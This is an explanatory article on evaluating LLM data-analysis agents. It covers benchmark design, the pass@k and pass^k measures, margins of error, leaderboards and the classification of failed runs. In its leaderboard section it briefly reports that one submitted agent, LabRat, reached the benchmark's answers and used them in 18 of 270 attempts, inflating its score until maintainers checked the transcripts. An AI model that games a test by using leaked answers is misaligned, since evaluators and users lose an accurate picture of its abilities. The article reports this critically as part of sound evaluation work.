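# Evaluating the robustness of LLM data-analysis agents beyond fixed benchmarks

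## What data-analysis agents do and how they are scored

A data-analysis agent is a language model that answers questions about data by running queries and code over several steps. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as how sales changed last quarter, and gets back a number, a chart or a short report. Software companies now sell these agents inside data warehouses, spreadsheets and chat programs, and some organisations build their own. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) names OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis as the first effective commercial agent of this kind.

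The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "data agent" for systems whose later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones. This definition excludes a program that only turns a question into a single database query.

### From question to answer

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools, typically a database connection and a place to run Python. On each turn, the model writes a query or code, and the harness runs it and returns the output as text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of more code. The transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their outputs. Some papers call it a trace, a trajectory or a log.

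Zhou and colleagues represent a run as a sequence of triples, each consisting of an action, the observation it returns, and the state of the data after the action. The observation shows only part of that state. For example, an agent that has just merged two tables may see only the first five rows of the result and miss an error in row 40,000.

A data-analysis agent answers a question in roughly the same way a human analyst does. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) gives the example of asking which pairs of pickup and drop-off ZIP codes are the most unreliable for New York taxi trips, meaning they have the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times. The agent first has to find the table that holds the trips and query it for the right columns. It then has to clean the data, since a trip with a missing end time would distort the result. Next, it computes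 a typical and a near-worst travel time for each pair. Finally, it interprets the ranking, since a pair with only six trips could top the list by chance.

A shorter run from Hu and colleagues shows the loop. The agent receives a file of countries with their happiness scores and has to find the variable that correlates most strongly with the score. It loads the file and computes correlations across all columns, but Python stops with an error because it cannot convert the text "Switzerland" to a number. On the next turn, the agent infers from the error that some columns hold text, keeps only the numeric ones and recomputes the correlations.

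### Errors without an error message

The Switzerland mistake was an easy one to repair because it stopped the program. Plenty of mistakes in data work do not. Suppose a shop has three orders, of 100, 200 and 300, so that sales total 600. An agent joins the orders to a table of customer addresses, perhaps to break sales down by region later, and the customer behind the 200 order has two address rows. The join matches that order twice:

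| Order | Customer | Address | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | home | 100 |
| 2 | Ben | home | 200 |
| 2 | Ben | work | 200 |
| 3 | Cleo | home | 300 |

The sum is now 800, and no error message appears. The average does not reveal the mistake either, because 600 divided by three orders and 800 divided by four rows both equal 200.

A silent error is a wrong result that raises no error message and looks plausible. Xu and colleagues name joins that multiply rows, misplaced filters and unhandled empty cells as common faults that "can silently invalidate results".

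Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed 54 of the 257 public questions in their benchmark, and in 37 of those failures the Python interpreter never reported an error. Some of the 37 may have been unusable answers rather than plausible wrong ones; the count does not separate the two. In total, GPT-4 got through 198 questions without an interpreter error and answered almost one in five of them wrongly. Newer models will fail less often than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a duplicated row still won't trigger an error message.

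### Scoring against a reference answer

In the usual test, an agent receives a question and some data, and a program compares its final answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers match. A fixed benchmark uses the same tasks, data and scoring rules for every agent, which makes their scores comparable.

Hu and colleagues built InfiAgent-DABench, to their knowledge the first benchmark for data-analysis agents. They collected data files from GitHub and had GPT-4 write questions about them, guided by a list of concepts from interviews with professional analysts. Open questions have many acceptable answers, so GPT-4 also wrote constraints that fix the method and format of each answer, which lets a program grade it. OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis produced the reference answers by trying each question three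 times, and the team kept an answer only if all three tries agreed. Human experts then reviewed the items and kept 85% of them. The finished set has 603 questions on 124 files.

In one question, the agent works with a list of ship's passengers. It has to add up two columns that count relatives on board, call the result "FamilySize", and correlate it with the fare. The constraints require the Pearson coefficient and forbid any further cleaning. The agent's code prints 0.20510382556972825. A second model, GPT-3.5, then rewrites the agent's answer in the required format with two decimals. The result, 0.21, matches the reference answer, so the agent passes.

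The comparison is unambiguous because the benchmark's makers had already made all the decisions an analyst would normally make, such as which measure and columns to use and how to handle odd values. A user with a vague question needs help with those decisions.

Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because a tool that makes the duplicated-address mistake every time will give the same wrong answer in all three runs. The experts judged 93% of the reference answers correct before they removed the bad items, so agreement alone had let some wrong ones through. The agreement rule also dropped every question on which the tool's answers differed, so the set favours questions that an early agent could answer the same way three times.

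An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can in principle handle open-ended questions and differently worded answers. Hu and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, but it agreed with human experts only 67% of the time, so they kept exact matching. They also left out questions that call for a chart.

GPT-4 led the first ranking with 78.99%. A year later, *DatawiseAgent* (2025) listed 94.93% for an agent called Data Interpreter running on GPT-4o, a figure from Data Interpreter's own developers. With scores this close to 100%, the benchmark is no longer much use for distinguishing between good agents.

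Other benchmarks, some of them older, cover other parts of the work:

- Text-to-SQL sets, such as Spider (2018) and Spider 2.0 (2024), score the translation of a question into a database query.
- Data-science code sets, such as DS-1000 and ARCADE, score short pieces of Python. ARCADE has 1,082 problems in the form of notebooks.
- Multi-step sets, such as IDA-Bench, LongDS-Bench, DAComp and the Data Agent Benchmark, score longer analyses in which later operations build on earlier ones.

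In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) sorted the available tests by the activities they cover. Most tests concentrated on a few goal-directed activities, such as preparing data or building a model for a given target. Only a handful gave much weight to open-ended exploration or data management.

An agent's score on any benchmark depends on both the model and the harness. InfoQ (2026), citing Anthropic's account of its internal analytics, reports that Claude answered 21% of questions correctly without "skills", files that describe the company's analytical workflows and business context, and more than 95% with them. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, also put the figure at about 95%, and credit shared metric definitions and an evaluation suite as well as the skill files. These are the company's own figures on its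 own questions, but a gap of more than 70 points between two set-ups of Claude is a good reason to distrust any score that is reported with the model's name but no description of the harness.

### Running the same task more than once

Agents can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, but many evaluations don't measure this variation. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, the ordinary success rate, often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

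Two measures are based on repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced pass^k for work that an agent must get right every time.

Suppose two agents answer the same ten questions over repeated runs. Agent A answers eight correctly and fails the other two on every run. Agent B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each run.

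| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |

An ordinary benchmark score does not show the difference between Agent A and Agent B. This difference matters a lot to users, because they can learn which questions not to give Agent A, while any answer from Agent B might be wrong.

The formulas in Agent B's row hold only if attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts share some hidden condition, the true pass^k is at least as high as the formula gives, and usually higher. For example, a misleading column name could make all three attempts fail. It is therefore safer to estimate pass^k directly from recorded runs. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of k-run subsets in which every run succeeded, and averages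 this over tasks.

Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on three candidate programs and keep the one that passes. In data analysis it overstates the agent's usefulness, because users often can't tell which answer is correct. A manager who runs the sales question three times and gets 600, 800 and 600 has no test to identify the correct total, and a majority vote gives the wrong one if the join error is the more common outcome. Pass^k is closer to what that manager needs.

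### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Accuracy is the share of an agent's answers that are correct. Consistency is how often the agent gives the same result when it repeats the same task. Robustness is the extent to which its analyses stay correct across the range of data, wording, tools and questions that users bring.

An agent can have one of accuracy, consistency and robustness without the others. An agent that joins orders to addresses every time reports 800 on every run, so it is consistent but always wrong. Agent B is fairly accurate but inconsistent. A third agent might report 600 on every run until someone renames the column "amount" to "order_value", or asks for "turnover" instead of "total sales". That agent looks accurate and consistent on a fixed benchmark, and its score would not show that it lacks robustness.

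*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for consistency and robustness. Consistency on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Neither score means much without the agent's accuracy, since an agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency.

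The study applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool failures and with changed data formats. Over that period, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded, although this should be the mildest change. The latest models handled rewording somewhat better.

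It is uncertain how far this carries over to data analysis, since one of the two benchmarks tests general assistance with web pages and files and the other tests customer service. Rabanser and colleagues also used a single harness for each benchmark and made only moderate format changes. A company database with three similar tables and no documentation is probably a harder test than a reordered list of fields.

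### Tasks outside the set

Most users' questions are not in any benchmark. Even for questions like those in the benchmark, a score of 79% on 257 questions has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way, and somewhat more here because the questions share only 52 files. Such scores are also an unreliable basis for choosing between agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

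More questions of the same kind would reduce sampling error, but they would not test whether an agent can handle a table with misleading column names, or a request for "active customers" in a firm with four definitions of the term. What can a user infer from a score on a fixed set of tasks about tasks outside it? How much more can the user learn about those tasks from transcripts, expert audits of finished analyses, use inside organisations, deliberate changes to data and tools, or repeated analysis of one dataset?

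## The Data Agent Benchmark: what 104 questions can show

The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) is a public set of 104 questions, each of which needs data from at least two databases. A group from Berkeley, the University of Washington and the software company Hasura PromptQL built it. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report a score of 57% for the best agent they tested. They also published every question and the score on every dataset, so outsiders can judge how meaningful that score is. DAB has grown from 54 questions on 12 datasets to 104 on 17, but the leaderboard results discussed below are for the smaller set.

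### From interviews to damaged data

Ma and colleagues spent about two months interviewing six enterprises that were building data agents, in fields from food services to healthcare, and analysing the responses. They asked each enterprise for the questions its users asked an agent, the layout of its databases, and the plan a human analyst would follow for each question. One enterprise, which sells project-management software, keeps customers and projects in PostgreSQL, sales accounts in Salesforce, invoices in MongoDB and documentation in a fourth system. Its users ask which deals are "at risk", a term whose definition an agent could not get from the tables. They mean deals that should close within 30 days but have less than a 50% chance of doing so, or customers with billing problems or falling usage.

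The interviews led to four properties that DAB's questions should have:

- The data sits in several databases with different query languages. All 104 questions have this property.
- Identifiers for the same thing don't match. A book may be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another (73% of questions).
- The agent has to extract facts from free text (84%).
- The question needs outside knowledge, for example that stock volatility has to come from prices adjusted for splits and dividends (62%).

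The enterprises' data is proprietary, so the team took open datasets, which are usually clean, and deliberately made them messy. In the book-review dataset, they deleted the columns for publisher, publication date and language, and had GPT-4o work the values into sentences in a column called "details". They changed the book identifiers so that they no longer matched between the two tables, then put the books in PostgreSQL and the reviews in SQLite. In a dataset of US government contracts, an amount may be written as "1500000", "1.5M" or "$1,050,000 + $450,000". The team also replaced characters in the contract numbers with look-alikes, such as the letter O for a zero, with a probability of about 10% per character. They did this separately in each table, so the same contract can have different numbers in different tables. Preparing each dataset took roughly 50 hours, including writing and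 checking the questions.

Damaging clean data lets the team take the reference answer from the original version, so they know the right total even where the table is corrupted. But the damage is artificial. Bad data in a company usually has a cause, such as a merger or a change of billing system, and an analyst who knows the cause can often undo the damage. Random character swaps have no such cause, and it's unclear whether this makes DAB harder or easier than a real warehouse.

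Each question has its own grading script, a short Python function that searches the agent's reply for the reference answer. The script looks for a value within a set tolerance if the answer is a number, and checks that every correct item appears if it is a list. Two authors wrote each question, its answer and its script. Two authors then solved every question independently and tested the scripts, and the team reworded any question that the two solvers had interpreted differently.

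### The scores, with and without hints

Ma and colleagues tested three models, each in a different harness, with five attempts per question. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini-3.1-Pro in a plain ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling one of four tools. In the main runs, the agents received a description of the databases and a file of hints about the damage. The researchers removed these aids in two further sets of runs.

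| Model | pass@1 | Without hints | Without hints or descriptions | Cost of main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% | $484 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% | $294 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% | $705 |

Even with five attempts per question, no agent scored above 70% (pass@5). In the main runs, no agent solved any question in the patents dataset, but in the runs without hints or descriptions, Claude got one of its 15 attempts on that dataset right.

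The table can't be used to rank the models, because the harness changes along with the model. Ma and colleagues also ran three models in the same ReAct harness on 54 of the cheaper questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 60%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55%, and the older GPT-5.2 scored 29%.

Removing the hints changes overall scores surprisingly little because large effects on individual datasets cancel out. On "music_brainz_20k", a dataset of song sales, GPT-5.5 fell from 67% to 27% without the hints and Gemini from 73% to 27%. On "civic_unstructured", which covers public building projects, all three agents did better without them, and GPT-5.5 rose from 20% to 48%. One reason a hint can hurt, according to Ma and colleagues, is that it applies to a whole dataset, so an agent may read about damaged identifiers while working on a question they don't affect. In one such case, an agent had the correct answer,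 concluded from the hint that it must be wrong, and replaced it with an incorrect one.

Ma and colleagues report that, on the government contracts dataset, agents without the hint never noticed the damaged contract numbers, did much less checking and returned wrong answers. Gemini's tool calls per attempt fell from 49 with the hint to 23 without it. But removing the hint lowered only GPT-5.5's score, from 50% to 38%. Gemini's rose from 40% to 42% and Claude's from 34% to 40%, so the extra work prompted by the hint apparently didn't improve their results.

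### How far chance could move the scores

The per-dataset scores can be used to estimate how much the overall scores might change if someone rebuilt DAB with 17 other datasets of the same general kind. GPT-5.5 ranges from 0% on "patents" to 100% on two datasets, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Dividing by the square root of 17 gives a standard error of about 7 points. With so few datasets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.12 (from the t-distribution) rather than the usual 1.96, so the margin is 15 points. With other datasets, GPT-5.5's score of 57% could plausibly have been anything from 42% to 73%.

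For a comparison between two agents, the right calculation starts from the difference between them on each dataset:

| | Mean over 17 datasets | Standard deviation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's score | 57.5 | 29.5 | ±15.2 |
| GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.9 | 14.8 | ±7.6 |
| GPT-5.5's lead over Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 9.9 | 22.3 | ±11.4 |

The intervals for both leads include zero, so DAB does not establish that GPT-5.5 would beat either of the other models on a new batch of datasets. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini on ten datasets, lost on four and tied on three. Almost half of its lead over Gemini comes from one dataset, "krama", where it scored 74% and Gemini scored 28%.

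Questions about the same dataset share its tables and its damage, so an agent that can't match the contract numbers is likely to fail several of them together. Counting the 104 questions as separate observations would ignore this and make the margin on the 57% too small, at about 10 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters, and question-by-question differences for comparing two models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the standard formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow on small sets. With 17 datasets, the 15-point margin is rough even with the larger multiplier.

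The team picked 17 open datasets that had several tables and some free text, so these aren't a random sample of the world's databases either. The margin of error accounts for chance in selecting among datasets like these, but not for how an undocumented company warehouse differs from them.

The ranking also depends on how scores are averaged. DAB first averages the questions within each dataset, then the 17 datasets, so that datasets with more questions don't dominate. But "deps_dev_v1", on software packages, has two questions and "cve", on security vulnerabilities, has ten, so one question about software packages counts for 2.9% of the total score and one about vulnerabilities for 0.6%. If every question counted equally, GPT-5.5 would score 55%, Claude 50% and Gemini 48%, which would move Claude ahead of Gemini into second place. Neither weighting is obviously right. Weighting by question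 would give two of the 17 datasets 22% of the weight, and there is no evidence that users' questions follow either pattern.

*LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, an agent's leaderboard submission by esagduyu (2026), reports an example of this problem. The same code scored 40% on "deps_dev_v1" in one run and 10% in another. The dataset has two questions with five attempts each, so the runs differed by three of the ten attempts. That difference moves the overall score on the older set of 12 datasets by 2.5 points.

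### The leaderboard

Under the rules in a March 2026 version of EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL's *Data Agent Benchmark* page, entrants should run all 54 original questions at least five times each and submit the answers. The benchmark had received 29 submissions by the time Ma and colleagues described the larger set.

The highest published score, 94.67%, is far above anything in their paper. Torres and Mills (2026) report it in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* for an agent from their company, permute.ai. The agent ranked first among 40 entries at the time of submission. Their system learns in advance what role each column and record in a dataset plays, for example that "buyer_id" and "customer_id" both identify a customer. It then passes the model only the parts that seem necessary to answer a question.

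This 94.67% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 57%, because the 57% includes five harder datasets that DAB added later. GPT-5.5 averages 63% on the 12 original datasets and 45% on the five newer ones, while Gemini averages 60% and 30%. The 94.67% is still far above both models' averages on the original datasets, but much of that gap probably comes from newer models and better harnesses in general. Torres and Mills also ran Claude Opus 5 in their own harness without the learned roles, and it scored 84%. The roles added the remaining 10.5 points, more than nine of which came from three datasets with nine questions in total.

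The 94.67% is a company's figure for its own product. Torres and Mills write that outsiders validated the results and that the system had no access to the answers, but they have not released the code. The LabRat entry shows why outside checks are necessary. Its developer first reported 58.0%. The maintainers found the score on one dataset suspiciously high and asked for the full transcripts, which showed that the agent could access the answers and had used them or outside labels in 18 of 270 attempts. The developer withdrew those attempts and corrected the score to 50.5%.

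If the permute.ai result holds up, the original set was nearly saturated within months of its release. Only 12 of the system's 270 attempts failed. Since "patents" accounts for 15 attempts, at least three of those passed, so the dataset is no longer unsolved. Future comparisons between strong agents will have to rely on the 104 questions.

### What the set leaves out and what the grading misses

Even a perfectly precise score on DAB could be a poor predictor of how well an agent handles the tasks users bring. The argument for this has several premises, some better supported than others.

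DAB leaves out some kinds of questions that users ask. People in the interviews wanted to know how to improve their support process, for example, but Ma and colleagues excluded such questions because they have no single correct answer. They also excluded questions that need email, web search or outside data providers, although the interviews had shown these to be common, because a live source may return something different tomorrow. Agents in DAB never change data or build statistical models. Average scores were below 40% on the analysis tasks in *DAComp*, a benchmark that does include open-ended business problems. It used different agents and a different grading method, so the figure isn't comparable with DAB's 57%. Still, an agent's success at finding the five best-rated businesses may not carry over to explaining a fall in sales.

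The grading scripts also pass some answers that a user would consider wrong, because they check only whether the correct answer appears in the reply. One question asks for the English-language fiction books with a perfect average rating of 5.0. Suppose an agent makes the ordinary mistake of leaving out the rating filter and lists every English-language fiction book in the table. The list includes all the correct titles, so by the published rule the agent passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they decided against checking for wrong additions because it would take human reviewers or an LLM judge, and they wanted grading to be cheap and reproducible. It is unknown how often agents benefit from this. The scripts can also reject a right answer in an unexpected format, and according to the LabRat submission, the maintainers have already relaxed some of them.

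Public questions can leak into training data, so that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. Ma and colleagues cite evidence of this for older text-to-SQL sets and give it as one reason for building DAB. But DAB is now public too, and most of its source data was public long before. Damaging the data helps only partly, because a model that remembers which section an old news article belongs to doesn't need to classify the text. For this reason the team cut off network access during their runs, which stops an agent from looking up the labels but not from remembering them. Leakage could explain the lower scores on the five newer datasets, but difficulty is the more likely cause. The "cve" dataset alone contains 95 MB of vulnerability records that agents have to clean and match, and DAB had been public for only about five months.

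Some reference answers are probably wrong. *Pervasive annotation errors break text-to-SQL benchmarks and leaderboards* (Jin, Choi, Zhu and Kang, 2026), which Ma and colleagues cite, audits two widely used sets and finds errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow. At such rates, a high score partly measures how well an agent reproduces the annotators' mistakes, and an agent loses points for correct answers where the reference is wrong.

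DAB's answers were checked much more carefully, which its smaller size made possible, but those for "patents" may still be faulty. The questions ask for technology areas with the highest exponential moving average of patent filings, a running average that gives more weight to recent years. The average needs a starting value, and analysts can reasonably choose different ones. The LabRat developer suspects that this choice, together with the choice of classification level, explains the zero score. Ma and colleagues attribute it to agents failing to read dates written in many different forms. Both could be true. permute.ai's agent passed some of these attempts, so the expected answers can be reached. Faulty answers would matter because one dataset in 17 is worth 5.9 points, the same as GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini.

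An agent may also be able to answer some questions without the data, either from general knowledge or by guessing from the wording. DSGym, a 2026 framework for testing and training data-science agents, reports that a substantial share of tasks in existing benchmarks can be answered without the data. Some DAB questions are open to guessing. One asks which of five stages a sales opportunity has reached, so a random choice would be right a fifth of the time. Most of the others ask for a specific count, amount or list of names, which is hard to guess. LabRat's results are slight evidence that knowing the answer in advance isn't the main route to success. On the song-sales dataset, it averaged only about three tool calls per attempt, often seemed to answer without running the necessary query, and was nearly always wrong. A direct test would be easy to run, since it only requires asking all 104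 questions with the databases disconnected. DAB's two reduced conditions don't test this, because they remove the descriptions and hints but leave the data.

DAB's score describes only how well an agent finds definite answers in messy but documented data. DAB omits open-ended questions and live sources, and its scoring is lenient towards wrong additions, though how lenient is uncertain. The strong evidence of leakage, wrong answers and tasks that don't need the data comes from other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues caution that accuracy on DAB does not imply that an agent is ready for deployment.

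### Why fixed sets are still useful

In *Evals for Data Agents*, a note on Shankar's talk about DAB, Husain (2026) remarks that a general benchmark serves a different purpose from a product evaluation. It is well suited to comparing two agents on identical work. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini has a margin of error of 8 points because both agents faced the same 17 datasets, and hard datasets tended to be hard for both. If each agent had received its own 17 datasets, with the same spread of scores, the margin would have been about 20 points. Without this gain in precision, developers would struggle to tell whether a change has helped. The comparison at permute.ai of Claude Opus 5 with and without learned roles is informative for the same reason, since the model and the questions stayed the same.

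A fixed set also catches regressions. If an agent solved the book-rating question on all five attempts last month and fails it on all five after a change to its instructions, the change is probably the cause. With a stream of new questions from users, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had got worse or the questions had got harder. The fixed questions don't need to be representative for this purpose, as long as the agent starts failing them when something important breaks.

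Fixed sets can also grow. DAB went from 54 to 104 questions but added only five datasets, so its precision improved less than the number of new questions suggests. If datasets continue to differ as much as they do now, DAB would need roughly 50 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of six points. At 50 hours each, the 33 additional datasets would take about 1,650 hours of work. Ma and colleagues spent $4,346 on 4,680 test attempts, and more datasets would raise the cost for every later user.

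*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from recurring skills in data-science work and checks which of them its tasks exercise. It has 344 tasks on 97 datasets in 15 domains, and it lists 433 skills. The list can reveal gaps that a question count cannot, such as when no task requires merging two customer lists. However, an agent that can use a skill in one task may fail when it has to combine that skill with another. The 433 skills form 93,528 possible pairs, and even if every task used ten skills, 344 tasks could cover at most 15,480 of those pairs. Many of the possible pairs will never occur in practice, but some of the ones that no task covers will.

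Another way to widen a benchmark is to make its tasks longer. *DSAgentBench* has 275 tasks that cover whole workflows on a real computer, with notebooks, browsers and databases. The best agent tested scores 56.7%.

Simulated users address a different gap, since a DAB agent receives one complete question and can't ask what it means. In IDA-Bench (2025), a language model plays a user who gives instructions one at a time, following an analysis that a person published on the data-science site Kaggle. The agent's final number has to match or beat the human one. ConDABench (2025) also tests agents in conversation, on questions with unclear goals and untidy data. Both get closer to the manager who says "active customers" and only later explains which ones. But the benchmark's makers have to set the simulated user's goal in advance so they can grade the result, while real users sometimes find out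 what they want by looking at the first answer.

Some of the problems would remain in a public set of any size. Its makers can include only the difficulties they have thought of or heard about, and DAB includes four that six enterprises reported. New questions leak once they are public, and agents become able to answer them. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, which has about 450 questions, was closing to validation requests in August 2026 ahead of a second version. Replacing the questions makes a set difficult again but breaks the comparison with earlier scores, which was the main reason for keeping it fixed.

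A public set also can't contain a particular company's tables and definitions. dbt Labs, which sells data software, built its benchmark ADE-bench to rank models, but later shifted the goal towards the context that agents receive because it concluded that this promised larger gains than better models. ClickHouse, a database company, designed a benchmark that any firm can fill with its own questions, arguing that no single model is best for everyone. Both companies sell to firms that would use such tools, but the reasoning is sound, because a firm that wants to know whether an agent understands "at risk" has to test it on its own deals. A private set uses the right tables and is less likely to leak. But someone at the firm still has to settle on one correct answer for each question, so it also has to leave out questions such as why sales are falling.

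## Reading failed runs and naming the failures

GPT-5.5's score of 57% on DAB doesn't show why the other attempts failed. An agent may need better documentation if it looks in the wrong table, or a better tool if it finds the right table but miscounts. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell which failure occurred.

Researchers who read failed runs often use open coding, a method borrowed from interview research. The reader starts without a list of categories, writes free notes on each transcript, and then derives categories from the notes. This is slower than using a ready-made list, but it can reveal mistakes that nobody had thought to list.

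### From notes to failure modes

The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Pick a sample of failed runs and read each one from start to finish.
2. Write down, in a sentence or two, the first mistake that led to the wrong answer. Agents try things and abandon them, so an early mistake that the agent corrected doesn't count.
3. Group the notes that describe the same kind of mistake.
4. Write a definition and an example for each group, clear enough for someone else to apply. Each group is now a failure mode.
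5. Label the remaining failed runs with these modes, by hand or with an LLM judge.
6. Have a second person or judge label the same runs independently, and measure how often the labels agree.

Ma and colleagues classified failures on DAB by reading failed runs. Two of them read 30 failed runs on the book-review dataset, which has three questions. One asks which decade of publication has the highest average rating, and the other two ask for lists of highly rated books. The first version of the paper mentions three readers and describes the process in more detail. One reader traced each run step by step and wrote down the main cause of failure. The others reviewed and grouped these notes, and all three discussed the groups until they agreed.

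Some of the failed runs show how notes turn into modes:

| What the agent did | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| Averaged each book's ratings, then averaged those averages by decade | Wrong plan |
| Left out the requirement of a perfect 5.0 average | Wrong plan |
| Loaded only 200 reviews and 500 books | Wrong plan |
| Searched for "English" without loading the column that states the language | Wrong data |
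| Took part of an ISBN, a book's catalogue number, for its year of publication | Faulty implementation |

The averaging mistake is easy to miss. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single rating of 5 and one with nine ratings of 3. The average of the two book averages is 4.0, but the average of the ten ratings is 3.2, so the wrong decade could rank first.

A run has a wrong plan if even perfect execution would not have produced the right answer. It has wrong data if the plan was sound but the agent used the wrong table or column. It has a faulty implementation if the plan and data were right but the code was wrong. Two more modes cover runs where the agent made no attempt and runs that ended in a technical fault, such as a timeout. Ma and colleagues wrote their own list because MAST, an existing list, describes failures among cooperating agents and has no category for choosing the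 wrong column.

### What went wrong in DAB

Reading all the failed runs by hand would have taken too long, so the team gave the failure mode definitions to GPT-5 and used it as an LLM judge. It labelled one failed run for each combination of question and agent, 196 in total. The judge received each run's transcript, the question, the reference answer and the definitions. It had to consider only the tool calls that fed into the final answer and normally choose a single failure mode. The team later repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4.

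| Failure mode | GPT-5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | 1% | 1% |

These shares cover only runs that finished with a wrong answer. Technical faults were rare.

In one faulty implementation, an agent had to work out the sex of each patient in a cancer dataset from text. It used a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that looked for "MALE". "FEMALE" contains those letters, so the pattern also matched women. This is a silent error, since a table with a filled-in column for sex looks normal.

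All three agents relied on regular expressions to extract facts from text. Only Claude used a language model instead, and only on the news article dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made tools for reading dates and names, but did not test whether this raises scores.

Husain reports that, in Shankar's work on DAB, agents also often wrote a plan at the start and kept to it after the data had contradicted it. The five modes don't capture this, because they classify failures by which part of the work was wrong, not by whether the agent had seen evidence of the mistake. The fix would also differ, because better date tools won't help an agent that ignores what it finds. An instruction to revise the plan after the first look at the data might help.

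### How reliable the labels are

One author checked GPT-5's labels on 30 runs, ten per agent. The author's labels matched GPT-5's exactly on 20 runs. On three more, the author had assigned an additional failure mode, and on the other seven the two disagreed. With only 30 runs, the true rate of exact matches could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Because only one person did the check, it is also unclear how often two people applying these definitions would agree.

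Ma and colleagues note that both LLM judges and the human rank the failure modes in the same order. But the gap between faulty implementation and wrong plan is 26 points with GPT-5 as the judge and only 2 points with GPT-5.4. The 2-point gap is about four runs out of 196, which could easily be chance. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 labelled 1,147 failed runs by five older models, and the split was 45% to 40%. So the claim that today's agents fail at implementation much more often than at planning depends on a single judge. Both judges found wrong data much less common than either of these failures.

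The percentages in the table could also match by coincidence while the judges disagree about individual runs. Counting how often two labellers agree doesn't fully solve this, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers go through 40 failed runs and decide for each whether the plan was wrong:

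| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| First reader: no | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The two readers agree on 32 of the 40 runs, or 80%. The first reader says yes to 25% of runs and the second to 30%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of runs and both would say no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so they would agree on 60% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, which means the readers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

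For wrong plan, wrong data and faulty implementation, Ma and colleagues report kappas between 0.42 and 0.46, which they call moderate. For wrong plan, this means the two judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, disagreed on roughly 50 of the 196 runs. Kappa for "no attempt" was 0.80, but that figure depends on a handful of runs. Kappa would be 0.80 if one judge gave the label to two runs and the other gave it to the same two and one more. Even a high kappa would not prove the labels right, since both judges are OpenAI models and could make the same mistakes.

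Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. Ma and colleagues give averaging the books' averages as an example of a wrong plan. But an example of faulty implementation in the judge's instructions is dividing by the number of distinct items instead of the number of records. In the question about decades, these are nearly the same mistake, so a judge could defend either label.

The judge also had to attribute each failure to the agent, because its instructions required at least one failure mode for every run and none covered a faulty reference answer or a grading script that rejected a correct reply. If the expected answers for "patents" do depend on an unusual starting value, the judge would still have recorded those failures as the agents' mistakes.

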